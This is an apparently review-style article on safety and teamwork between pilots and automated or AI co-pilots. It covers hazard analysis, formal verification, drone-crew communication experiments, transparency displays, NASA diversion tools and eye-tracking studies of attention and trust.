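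One possible remedy for the late handover, borrowed from airline practice, is to require the computer to keep climbing until the pilot has accepted control. The pilot may then start to steer before the computer has stopped, so the requirement must also specify whose command takes effect during the overlap. Working through the order in which the pilot and computer start and stop exposes both the gap in control and the conflict that a hasty remedy might create.

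The number of combinations grows quickly. If *n* controllers can each give or withhold *k* commands, there are 2 to the power of *n* × *k* combinations. Two controllers and one command give four, two of each give 16, and three of each give 512. Kopeikin and colleagues also list eight possible orders in which two controllers could start and stop two commands. Their algorithm keeps the number of combinations manageable and automates part of the search, but people still have to judge which combinations are dangerous in which situations.

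Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applied it to an early concept for laser links between aircraft and found that poor coordination, as well as broken parts, could cause a loss of communication. Kopeikin's comparison is useful evidence that the method identifies more possible causes. However, Kopeikin also developed the method, and finding more possible causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

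### Proving that an automated co-pilot meets its requirements

Once an analysis has produced requirements, engineers have to show that the design meets them. Testing alone isn't enough for an autonomous co-pilot, because its possible interactions with a person are too numerous and complex. Researchers at Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies therefore used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property. Neogi and colleagues studied a passenger service between rural areas and a city centre, with an airline-qualified pilot aboard.

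The researchers modelled the human as well as the machine, and gave each part of the system a kind of contract that specifies what the part guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For example, if the co-pilot guarantees an alert within one second of a sensor fault, and the engineers assume the pilot responds within five seconds of the alert, they can prove that the pilot responds within six seconds of the fault. If a real pilot takes ten seconds to respond to the alert, the conclusion is false for that flight, even though the proof is mathematically correct.

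The team also had to show that the co-pilot's software satisfied its part of the contract. They had built the software in Soar, a framework for decision-making agents, and translated it into a form they could analyse with a model checker, a program that searches the states a model can reach for any that break a stated rule. Separately, they introduced component faults into the system model to examine how these would affect the crew's interactions with the machine.

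Keeping the requirements and assumptions in one place helped the researchers catch conflicts as they changed the roles of the pilot and the co-pilot. But Neogi and colleagues warn that if everyone treats a single model as the source of truth, an error in it can cause several safeguards to fail together.

During a landing, satellite positioning, laser ranging and inertial sensors may disagree about where the aircraft is, and pilots differ in how large an error they want to hear about. One version of the co-pilot learned a pilot's preference through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The pilot's reaction to an alert determined the reward. The complete system also used that preference in deciding when to disable a sensor that seemed faulty.

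The researchers proved that an example system with a learning function of this kind meets every requirement. This is a stronger result than a set of successful test landings, because a proof covers every case in the model. But the proof covers only the written requirements, so a co-pilot could meet all of them and still have learned an alert setting that suits the pilot badly.

Deciding when the software should stop learning was difficult. If learning ends too early, the software may have picked up a few accidental responses instead of a stable preference. If it never ends, the co-pilot in service may behave differently from the one the engineers examined. The researchers ran 50 trials and tracked the scores the software assigned to its rules. After about 35 trials, the score for giving an alert settled around 1.70 and the score for staying silent around −1.60.

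The software may not have learned the right preference, even though its scores settled. The result depended on the starting values, and a different stopping rule could have produced a different final threshold. Neogi and colleagues therefore describe ending the training as "more an art than a science". The responses also came from a script. Real pilots are less consistent, and may welcome an early alert on one approach but find it distracting on another.

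The software raised fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight. The researchers also had to keep these preferences from interfering with each other. However, finer categories leave fewer examples for learning each preference.

### The gap in safety-assessment standards

Aircraft makers already have to consider the crew when they assess a design. Two standards from SAE International guide much of this work, and regulators recognise them as a way to show compliance. Analysts following them list how each function of the aircraft could fail, describe how they expect the crew to respond, and assess the effect on the aircraft and the people aboard.

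A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted may look tolerable when analysts assume that the pilot will recover. Neogi and colleagues argue that designers may not be able to count on the pilot if the pilot has too little time to respond or cannot keep track of the situation, or if the necessary skills have faded.

The industry has no well-established guidance on how to check assumptions about the crew, or on what evidence would justify them. Manufacturers follow their own internal processes, in which separate human factors teams may run simulator trials with pilots. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked SAE's safety and human factors committees to address the problem. By 2025, a subcommittee had begun to draft reports on how safety and human factors specialists should work together.

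Human–autonomy teams make the gap more serious, because the standards implicitly treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool. Engineers have long experience of how crews handle conventional failures, but no comparable record of how a pilot responds when the computer diverts the aircraft on its own during a radio call. They will need new research to justify their assumptions about that pilot.

### Hazards and people outside the model

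Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State concluded that engineers cannot rely on verification to assure safety if the design model omits a safety-critical scenario. For example, a model of the air taxi might include batteries, pads and traffic but no sick passengers. Engineers could then prove that the computer always selects the nearest free pad, but the proof would not show whether that choice is safe for a passenger who needs a hospital.

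The Iowa State group developed an extension called STPA+ to find such omissions before verification begins. It looks for safety constraints that the designers defined incorrectly, process models with the wrong limits, and inadequately designed controllers. This should catch some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed in a proof, but the analysts still need to know the operation well enough to recognise that something is missing.

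Harel (2026) objects that even STPA assumes analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. He argues that this is a fundamental limitation, which becomes apparent as systems in which people and technology interact grow more complex. The objection is strongest for a team whose members, links and powers change during a flight, because designers cannot foresee every arrangement. The method is still useful, because crews may never have to face the hazards that analysts do find.

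Simulation can help search for some of the missing cases. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* (Volkova, 2026) presents a testbed for autonomous drone operations. It addresses mismatches between what the software optimises and what the team wants, which may go unnoticed in routine operations and cause a catastrophe under stress. For example, a delivery drone that always chose the fastest route might seem to serve the team well until an emergency made speed less important than keeping clear of people. But a simulation's designers also have to choose which kinds of stress to include.

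Pilots can perform worse or better than a model assumes. A pilot may miss an alert, misunderstand it or respond later than the analysis assumes. A pilot may also save an aircraft by improvising when no checklist applies, and engineers cannot easily model an action that nobody has planned. Neogi and colleagues note that researchers have little data on how people succeed in such situations, because they have mostly studied human error. A model built from that research could make replacing the pilot look safer than it is, because it would include the errors that pilots make but omit the accidents that they prevent.

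In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025), the same NASA researchers call for studies of how the whole team performs and how people respond to unforeseen dangers, and for ways to assure that learned components are correct and harmless.

Neogi and colleagues expect even good research to miss some hazards, so they recommend introducing new forms of teaming in stages, beginning with work such as fighting wildfires or providing hurricane relief, where the benefits may justify more risk. Operators would collect data to reveal problems before they caused even a near miss. This would still expose people to unidentified dangers, so Neogi and colleagues want the risk to fall on people who stand to benefit substantially.

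## Experiments on communicating intent

Experimenters can test engineers' assumptions about pilots and operators by having people fly a simulated aircraft with a machine partner, or with a hidden person they believe is a machine. Experimenters can record who tells whom what, how early, and whether it helps.

### A drone crew of three

Researchers at Arizona State University built a simulated ground station where a team of three uses a drone to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits near each target. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate by text chat. They have to work together to get a good photograph, because the zoom and shutter speed must suit the drone's altitude and airspeed.

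The researchers worked out the order in which the team should send messages at each target. First the navigator sends the pilot the target and its limits. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good. Without that last message, the pilot doesn't know whether to go around again or head for the next target.

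A crew member can volunteer information or wait until someone asks for it. The researchers call these pushing and pulling, and divide pushes by pulls to get an anticipation ratio. A crew that volunteers information 60 times and makes 30 requests has a ratio of 2. A high ratio suggests that people know what their colleagues will need, although a crew could also raise it by sending updates that nobody uses.

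A separate score measures the crew's efficiency at each target. It starts at 1,000 points and drops by one for every second the drone spends inside the target's radius, and by another 200 if the crew fails to get a good photograph. A crew that spends 90 seconds inside the radius and gets a good photograph scores 910.

### Believing that the pilot is a machine

The first experiment, in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, compared drone crews in which the navigator and photographer thought the pilot was a "synthetic" agent with crews in which they knew the pilot was a person in another place. A randomly chosen participant flew the drone in every crew, and only these beliefs differed. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions, the first four with 11 to 13 targets each and the last with 20.

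People who believed the pilot was synthetic liked it more, reported a lower workload and offered it more suggestions, but their crews planned ahead less and were less efficient at the targets. There was no software pilot, so faulty software cannot explain this, and the belief itself seems to have changed how people worked. They may have assumed that a machine did not need a plan or that it already had one, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

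The researchers also measured how repetitive each crew's message pattern was. For every minute of a mission, they recorded a 1 for each crew member who sent a message and a 0 for each who didn't. They compared every minute with every other minute and marked a point on a grid for each pair in which all three crew members' entries matched. If the patterns of minutes 3, 4 and 5 recur in minutes 20, 21 and 22, the marks form a diagonal line three points long.

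Determinism is the share of all marked points that lie on such lines:

DET = [sum of L × P(L) for all L ≥ m] ÷ [sum of L × P(L) for all L ≥ 1]

Here L is the length of a diagonal line, P(L) is the number of lines of that length, and m is the length of the shortest line that counts as a repetition, often two points. For example, a grid with 12 isolated points, four lines of length 2 and two lines of length 5 has 12 + 8 + 10 = 30 points. The lines contain 18 of them, so determinism is 60 percent.

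The researchers illustrated the measure with two individual crews. The one that knew its pilot was human scored 46 percent, and the one that believed its pilot was synthetic scored 77.6 percent. Across the experiment, crews that believed their pilot was synthetic also had more repetitive patterns. Repetition was associated with poorer efficiency at the targets, and this association was stronger in those crews.

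Determinism does not measure what the messages say, and any minute when all three people are silent matches every other silent minute. A high value can therefore come from a smooth routine or from a crew that has stopped talking.

### A software pilot against two kinds of human

In the second experiment, real software served as the pilot in ten of the thirty crews. The researchers had built it in ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought, and it could read and write a limited range of English. Ten other crews had an ordinary participant as pilot, and the last ten had a trained member of the research team, who asked for and supplied information at the right moments. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also compares three team configurations to understand how people work with such an agent.

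| Pilot | Volunteering and asking | Message pattern | Efficiency at targets | Unexpected problems overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Crew asked more than it volunteered | Rigid | Lowest | About as many as with an ordinary pilot |
| Ordinary participant | Crew volunteered more than it asked | Unstable | Middle | About as many as with the software |
| Trained researcher | Crew volunteered more than it asked | Between the two | Highest | Most |

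Crews with the software did as well on the overall mission score as crews with a novice human pilot, although the software's crews took longer to deal with each target. Both did worse than crews with the trained researcher. The software could request the information it needed for flying, but it had little representation of what the photographer or navigator needed from it.

That weakness also affected how the rest of the crew communicated. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, describe the effect as entrainment, in which one member's timing and habits shape everyone else's. People who worked with the software also shared less information with each other, while the trained researcher seemed to get crewmates to share more. Johnson and colleagues think the cause was the software's limited ability to communicate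 rather than the fact that it was a machine.

In the three example grids from this experiment, determinism was 52 percent for the software, 34 percent for the ordinary pilot and 47 percent for the trained researcher. Much of the repetition in the software crew's grid came from stretches when nobody wrote anything. The researchers conclude that crews do best when they are neither rigid nor disordered, because they need a routine but must be able to leave it when something unexpected happens. The results fit this conclusion, but the trained researcher also knew the task far better than the participants did, which would have improved the scores whatever the pattern of messages.

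The software was built well before today's language models. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reported on the project after nearly five years of work. The researchers had to train participants to phrase their messages so that the software could process them, which would hardly be necessary with a current language model. But fluent English alone would not solve the problem of timing. A language model may answer every question well and still fail to announce a change of speed before the photographer has to ask about it.

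### When equipment or the pilot fails

In the third experiment, a trained experimenter in another room played the software pilot and imitated its way of communicating, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. During the missions, the researchers introduced failures that affected the information on a crew member's display, as well as errors by the supposed software pilot. On the last mission, the crews also faced a cyber-attack.

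Over time, the crews volunteered more information, asked for less and worked faster at the targets. But they all went through the same programme, so ordinary practice could account for the improvement. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's errors. They handled the cyber-attack worst, but it came only once, on the mission with the most targets, so the heavy workload may have contributed.

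The averages hide how differently two crews fared on that last mission. One wrote more messages during each of the three failures and overcame them all. The other also wrote more when a display failed, and recovered. But its navigator sent no messages while the pilot was making an error, and the crew overcame neither that error nor the attack. The navigator's silence was a clear sign of trouble, but an observer could not have told which crew was in trouble from their determinism values, which differed only slightly (48 and 54 percent).

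### Thirty crews and three kinds of training

Johnson and colleagues then tested whether training could help crews handle such failures better. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from the university and the surrounding area and formed 30 crews, each made up of two participants and a hidden experimenter who played the "synthetic" pilot. Ten crews received coordination training, ten received trust-calibration training, and ten received only the basic instruction that all the crews had.

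The coordination training worked mainly by example. During one 40-minute practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of the usual 60 before sending information or asking for something overdue. The participants also viewed slides about the information each crew member could see and were encouraged to share it. In the calibration training, participants were told in slides that the agent was still in development and would make mistakes. The pilot then delayed a reply during practice, and a researcher told the participants to send their message again because the agent might be malfunctioning.

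Five missions followed, four of them with failures. In what Johnson and colleagues call automation failures, equipment broke down, so that the photographer, for example, lost the flight data or could no longer send messages to the pilot. In autonomy failures, the pilot itself went wrong, for instance by repeatedly asking for information it had already received. The simulated cyber-attack also counted as an autonomy failure. The pilot headed for an enemy location while writing messages as if the drone were on course, so a crew that had learned to take its stated intent at face value would have missed the attack. The crew had to notice the contradiction and report it through a separate intelligence channel.

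Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's errors, but neither prediction held. The three groups overcame equipment failures about equally often, and the crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's errors than the control group did (p = 0.024, the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect).

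One explanation is that the two kinds of failure called for different skills. When the pilot kept misunderstanding, somebody had to keep sending accurate information promptly, which the coordination crews had practised. When the photographer's link to the pilot failed, the crew had to send messages through the navigator instead, and practising the normal sequence more quickly doesn't teach people to do that.

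The coordination crews also had higher anticipation ratios than both other groups in missions where the pilot had returned to its slower behavior. They were more efficient at targets than the control group (p = 0.007), but not clearly more efficient than the calibration group (p = 0.16). With only ten crews in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that its statistical power may have been low.

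Calibration training affected what participants said about the pilot more than their behavior. Trained participants' agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, and ended higher than in the other two groups. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no such difference. The training did not clearly improve performance either. This may be because only the pilot could steer, so a participant who correctly distrusted it had no other way to reach the target.

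Because a hidden person played the machine, the researchers could stage the same error for every crew and test abilities that no software yet had. The study is good evidence that people respond to a partner's timing when they think the partner is a machine. It cannot show whether engineers could build an autonomous pilot with that timing, or what mistakes such a pilot would make outside the script.

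### Displays that give reasons

A display can provide information before anyone asks for it. The transparency model proposed by Chen and colleagues divides this information into the machine's plan, its reasons, and its forecast, including the uncertainty. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) summarises tests of the model in three simulated military tasks. Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that planned perimeter defence, and other researchers studied infantry support and convoy route planning.

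Barnes and colleagues report that with greater transparency, operators accepted the agent's bad plans less often and also rejected its good plans less often. A display that only made the agent more persuasive would have led operators to accept more bad plans, so they were using the extra information to tell good plans from bad ones. Their trust stayed the same or rose, even though the display showed where the agent's model of the world was wrong. The agent remained useful despite its errors because operators could see when to overrule it.

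The main weakness of these tests is that each decision was independent of the ones before, and the situation didn't change while the operator was deciding. The perimeter could not come under attack while the operator was still reading. If the air-taxi pilot spends ten more seconds reading the computer's reasons, the aircraft uses more battery and the pilot has less time to look for the helicopter. Results have also been mixed on whether fuller displays add to the operator's workload. A gain in correct decisions at a desk may therefore shrink or disappear in flight, depending on how long the display takes to read.

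Barnes and colleagues want the operator and the agent to communicate in both directions. In their example, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the need becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the importance of timeliness and see what the agent proposes, or suggest a drone instead and have the agent work out the consequences. The human remains the senior partner but doesn't have to replan from scratch.

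### NASA's search for a substitute co-pilot

NASA researchers took up two-way communication while studying whether one airline pilot could fly with help from automation and the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes six simulator studies. In the first, ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and at separate stations. Pilots sitting together can acknowledge a change with a nod. When the pilots were separated, they became unsure who had control of the aircraft, whether the other was entering a new altitude, and whether an entry had already gone into the computer.

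The researchers responded with indicators that showed who was responsible for what, along with shared charts and a video link. They tested these with 18 crews. When the indicators were available, crews spent more time communicating and shared more of the information that mattered for the decision. But ground operators helping one captain stopped doing their other task, steering aircraft around bad weather. The researchers concluded that an operator who takes on an aircraft in trouble must first hand over their other aircraft.

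In the third study, 35 airline pilots played the ground operator. Some had been following the flight before it got into trouble, while others received it with little more than a brief request for assistance. The researchers found no difference in performance between the two groups. This suggests a newcomer with good displays can catch up quickly, at least in the kinds of emergency they simulated.

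Automation did more of the work in the fourth study, in which five dispatchers and five pilots looked after several aircraft. A planning tool recommended airports for diversions and rated their risks. The participants liked it, but one was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" among weather, distance and time, so relied more on personal judgement. The system's synthetic voice also talked over the participants.

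For the fifth study, the researchers let the operator see and adjust the weights of the factors in the tool's recommendation. The operator could choose one of 13 "plays", which are prepared responses to particular problems. Each play set the weights, shown as sliders, and displayed a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. An operator who thought that arriving soon mattered more than the services at the airport could move two sliders and get a new list of airports. The sliders showed the operator what the recommendation depended on and let the operator communicate priorities to the computer. The operator still had to carry out any diversion.

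Four dispatchers and two pilots each managed about 30 aircraft with and without these features. They preferred having the features, and their workload was lower with them, according to both their ratings and their eye movements. The results are promising, but six participants are too few to measure the design's benefit.

The researchers then installed the tools on a tablet in a simulated airline cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the tools and three without. The pilots clearly preferred having the tools, but rated their situation awareness, workload and trust no differently with them. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that pilots reported a lower workload. They may have said so in comments, and a real reduction may have been too small to show up in 12 pilots' ratings. The preference is better established than any gain in safety. Pilots may reasonably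 like a tool because it makes decisions feel easier, so a regulator would also want to know whether it improves those decisions.

### Surveillance with an automated pilot

For *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a mock cabin for a crewed aircraft that flies itself, with one person aboard to identify ships. The NASA participants knew how to fly or dispatch aircraft, but of the 27 participants whose data this team analysed, 22 had no flight experience and only one had a licence.

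Each participant worked with four versions of the automated pilot. The first flew a search pattern and went wherever the person clicked. The second treated a click as a request, which it could refuse with an alert but no explanation. The third went where the person clicked but steered around the danger zones of enemy ships, and marked its planned detour on the screen. The fourth could suggest a better search pattern for the person to accept or reject. Participants used every version in an easy scenario with 10 slow ships and a hard one with 20 faster ships.

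After each scenario, the researchers asked one question about the situation, such as how many ships of a certain type had appeared. Participants answered correctly in 79 percent of the easy scenarios and 61 percent of the hard ones. In the hard scenarios, they did best with the version that proposed search patterns. Having to judge a suggestion may have kept them involved, although a single question tests only a little of what someone knows about a flight.

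Participants found the second version the most frustrating, and in interviews they mainly blamed the unexplained refusals. Agbeyibor and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that shared authority without transparency would reduce both awareness and perceived performance. Their other results don't fit that interpretation well. In the easy scenarios, participants were most aware of the situation with this version, and on average they also rated their own performance highest with it.

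The version that avoided ships used a mathematical safeguard called a control barrier function. If a ship's weapons reach a distance D and the aircraft is at a distance d from the ship, the software calculates h = d² − D², which is positive outside the danger zone and zero at its edge. The software limits how fast h may fall, and tightens the limit as h approaches zero. This keeps the aircraft out of the danger zone as long as at least one steering command satisfies the limit for every ship. From the commands that do, the software chooses the one closest to the direct route.

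Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, compared this behaviour with the version that simply went where the person clicked. With the detours, the aircraft suffered less damage and the results were more predictable, but missions took longer, which a crew short of time or fuel might not want. Because the display showed each detour in advance, the person could see the reason for a turn and choose a different destination.

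### Getting to know an uncrewed partner

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), participants flew one aircraft and directed a second, uncrewed one, which is closer to how a fighter pilot would work with an uncrewed wingman. The pair had four minutes to identify ships and their weapons. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within its range, and the uncrewed aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

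The 60 participants formed three equal groups. One group read a six-page document about how the partner chose its targets and what it was good at. Another played a practice round with the partner. The control group learned only how to give the partner commands. All participants then played four rounds, in which they could let the partner decide what to do, set its priorities or send it to a particular point.

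The two groups that had prepared, one by reading and one by practising, gave the partner the dangerous work of identifying weapons more often than the control group did, especially in the early rounds. The control group moved toward the same strategy later. Average scores barely differed, at 1,287 points for the reading group, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group. The prepared groups did slightly better on a three-question quiz about what the partner would do, but chance could explain that difference.

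The readers' strategy helps explain why a better division of work didn't produce higher scores. Many left all the risk to the partner. This strategy typically earned about 1,300 points: 600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged. To earn a bonus for finishing early, they would have had to identify some weapons themselves. The document had correctly told them that the partner was tougher, but many relied too heavily on that fact. People who had practised experimented more and were more willing to let the partner decide for itself, but they reported greater effort and frustration.

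Participants said it was most useful to know how the partner made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during a round. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration.

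The participants came from a university, and all had played video games regularly. Their results can show how newcomers get to know an unfamiliar partner, and whether they understand a written description quickly enough to use it. But combat pilots have habits, training and fears that a game with a four-minute time limit doesn't reproduce. The partner also followed fixed rules, so the study cannot show how people would learn to work with software whose behaviour changes as it learns.

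### Telling a wingman or letting it infer

Most participants preferred to set priorities for the partner, and kept it in that mode more than 70 percent of the time. Seven preferred to direct it from point to point, and often became so absorbed that they neglected their own aircraft. The partner's automatic mode removed that work, but it chose targets based on its own remaining health and the positions of the ships, and did not infer what the person wanted.

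A pilot could send many fewer messages to a wingman that could infer intent. If the pilot turned toward one group of ships, the wingman might search the other group without an order. Barnes and colleagues explain why inferring intent is difficult with the example of telling a robot to put down a glass of water. A person knows without asking that the glass belongs on a table and that nobody wants it dropped. A pilot who orders a wingman to "go ahead and look" probably doesn't mean that it should fly into missile range, but might mean that if the wingman is the only expendable aircraft.

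The NASA researchers designed their tools around discussing goals explicitly rather than inferring them. Setting a slider takes longer than a correct guess, but the pilot and the wingman can both see the setting. If the wingman guesses wrong, the pilot may not notice until it acts, and may by then have made plans based on a different goal.

Like the simulated robot that shows soldiers how it interprets their actions, a wingman could display its current guess about the pilot's intent, such as "covering the northern group", and the pilot could correct it with one word. This would require the pilot's attention only when the guess was wrong, but it would work only if the pilot noticed the display. Designers would also have to decide which guesses the wingman may act on in a fast fight before the pilot has time to object.

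## Eye-tracking studies of joint attention

An autonomous wingman can infer a pilot's intent partly from where the pilot is looking. Gaze can also suggest which hazards the pilot has missed. Researchers have built assistants that use gaze in these ways, but they have tested them mostly in simulators and with people who are not professional pilots.

### What an eye tracker records

Eye-tracking glasses shine infrared light at the eyes and film the pupils and the reflections from the corneas. Software uses these images to calculate the direction of gaze and matches it to video of the wearer's view. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025), which used such glasses in a ship simulator, also lists the distance of the object in focus and pupil diameter as useful data.

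A fixation is a pause between eye movements, when the gaze rests on one place. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest and count the fixations in each. *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) used 19 areas, including the airspeed indicator, the tank pressure gauge and the left, front and right windows. Dwell time is the share of time a person spends looking at one area. A pilot who looks at the battery display for six seconds in every minute has a dwell time of 10 percent for that display.

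Dwell time does not reveal the order in which a pilot looks at things. Suppose two pilots each divide their time equally between three displays. One always goes from the map to the battery to the radio and back to the map, while the other picks the next display at random. A measure called gaze transition entropy can tell them apart:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of glances that fall on display i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next glance after i goes to j. The first pilot scores 0 because the next glance is always predictable, and the second scores 1 because there are always two equally likely choices. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) found in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* that entropy fell when a tracking task needed more continuous monitoring.

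All these measures are only proxies for attention. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, describe two ways people overlook what is in front of them. In inattentional blindness, someone absorbed in a task fails to notice an object in plain view. In change blindness, someone misses a change in a scene after even a brief interruption to their view. Eye tracking can also underestimate a pilot's attention, because people notice sounds and movements without turning their eyes.

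### Comparing the pilot's gaze with the computer's

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes Air-Guardian, a flight controller the team built at MIT. It leaves the flying to the pilot while the pilot and the computer attend to roughly the same part of the scene, and takes over when they don't.

The computer flies using a neural network trained to imitate two hours of expert flying in a simulator. The network turns an image into steering commands, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp finds the parts of the image that influence those commands most. For each pixel, the algorithm follows every path through the network, multiplies the strengths of the signals along each path, and adds up the results. The pixels with the highest totals stand out on a saliency map. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.

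The controller then reduces each map to a single point, its weighted centre:

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ is its weight on the map. If the two centres are further apart than a set threshold, the network takes over. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but the text states the rule clearly. The controller can in principle blend the two sets of commands, but in the simulator trial, control passed completely from one to the other.

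A single point can't show that a network is responding to several parts of an image. Suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and the network responds equally to obstacles at pixels 10 and 90. The centre is at pixel 50, where there may be nothing, yet a pilot looking there would appear to agree with the network. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose maps highlight the goal, and they acknowledge that other types would need criteria beyond this distance.

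In the simulator, six people with no training in the task steered an aircraft through a canyon. The researchers chose untrained participants because the network was no better than a professional pilot. Each participant flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. They collided on 46 percent of flights alone and on 23 percent with the guardian (p = 0.0004). But the network had learned from experts, so beginners might have crashed less under any arrangement that let it do some of the flying. Testing whether gaze was a good trigger would have required comparing Air-Guardian with a version that took over at random, or whenever the aircraft came close to a wall.

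In the field trial, six people flew a small drone toward a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight without. With the guardian, the drone's top speed was 29 percent lower on average. Its largest deviation from a straight path was about 17 percent smaller, although that result was borderline (p = 0.05). Part of this work replaced the pilot's gaze with the saliency map of a network trained to imitate a pilot. The map shows what the imitation depended on, which may not be where a real pilot would look.

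The paper's proof that the controller keeps the aircraft safe assumes that the network's own commands are safe. The paper also treats the pilot's attention map as a measure of how the pilot's commands would change if the image changed. That is a reasonable description of a saliency map, but a pilot can look at a tower without using it to steer.

Yin and colleagues also point out that nothing checks the pilot's commands when the pilot is looking where the network indicates, so a pilot who looks straight at an obstacle and steers into it gets no help. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software, tested on a modified F-16, that adjusts unsafe commands based on the state of the aircraft, wherever the pilot is looking. Yin and colleagues argue that gaze could reveal danger earlier than such a system can, but their trials did not measure how much earlier.

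### Overlap without joint attention

Air-Guardian tracks the pilot's gaze to check roughly whether the pilot and the computer are attending to the same thing. The pilot does not see the result and has no equivalent way to follow the computer's attention, so the two do not have joint attention. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* mentions feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, might show more intuitively when the guardian takes control. Such an indicator would show the pilot who is flying, but not what the network is responding to.

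Air-Guardian also treats any large difference between the pilot's attention and the computer's as a lapse by the pilot. In the air taxi, both were responding to real hazards, and a controller like Air-Guardian could have taken control from the pilot, who was the only one watching the helicopter. A computer could instead check with the pilot first by pointing out what it is responding to, as the brigade commander did, and take over only if there is no time for an answer.

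Two human pilots do not need to look at the same things all the time either. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that research on how they divide their attention is limited, even though accident investigators have often criticised crews' monitoring. Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, reports that researchers could distinguish the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring by gaze alone. An earlier simulator study of eight crews, *Pilot flying vs. pilot monitoring during the approach phase* (2016), found that the two looked around in similar ways. Both findings could be right, since an analysis of scanning patterns may pick up differences that averages hide.

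These studies compared pilots' gaze but did not test gaze sharing, in which a display shows each pilot where the other is looking. Such a display could reveal that neither pilot has checked the fuel for several minutes. But a moving marker of the other pilot's gaze might be distracting, and if the pilots started following each other's gaze, they could check less between them.

### Whether trust reduces checking

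Researchers at Old Dominion University and NASA have studied how trust relates to gaze, using a NASA program called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while monitoring engine gauges. A warning light helps them with the gauges but is sometimes wrong.

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, analysed data from 34 students who tracked a drifting target and managed fuel. In each of two 20-minute blocks, a warning light gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms, so 70 percent of its warnings were correct. The target drifted more often in one block than in the other. The researchers told half the students to track the target better than they had in practice, and let the other half track it less well.

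| Measure | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the tracking task | 32% | 46% |
| Time looking at the engine gauges | 13% | 11% |
| Time looking at the fuel task | 45% | 36% |
| Response to a correct warning | 2.83 seconds | 3.34 seconds |
| Trust in the light's performance (5 to 60), tracking prioritised | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Trust in the light's performance (5 to 60), tracking relaxed | 45.5 | 40.4 |

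When tracking became harder, the students looked at the gauges less, and those with the relaxed target also trusted the light less. Sato and colleagues suggest that busy people see too little of an aid's behaviour to judge it properly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the students who prioritised tracking spent even less time on the gauges (10 percent against 14), yet their trust did not change with the difficulty.

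Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined the results of three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They found that people who had more trust in an automated aid's performance looked less often at the task it was helping with. Trust based on understanding how the aid worked, or on its designers' intentions, showed no such link. The finding is a correlation and may work in both directions, since someone who rarely checks an aid also sees fewer of its mistakes.

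*Measurement of Trust in Automation* explains that researchers usually interpret frequent looking as a sign of low trust. The 2022 experiment shows why a cockpit computer should not rely on this interpretation. A pilot who rarely looks at a display may trust it completely, or may trust it less than before but be too busy to look.

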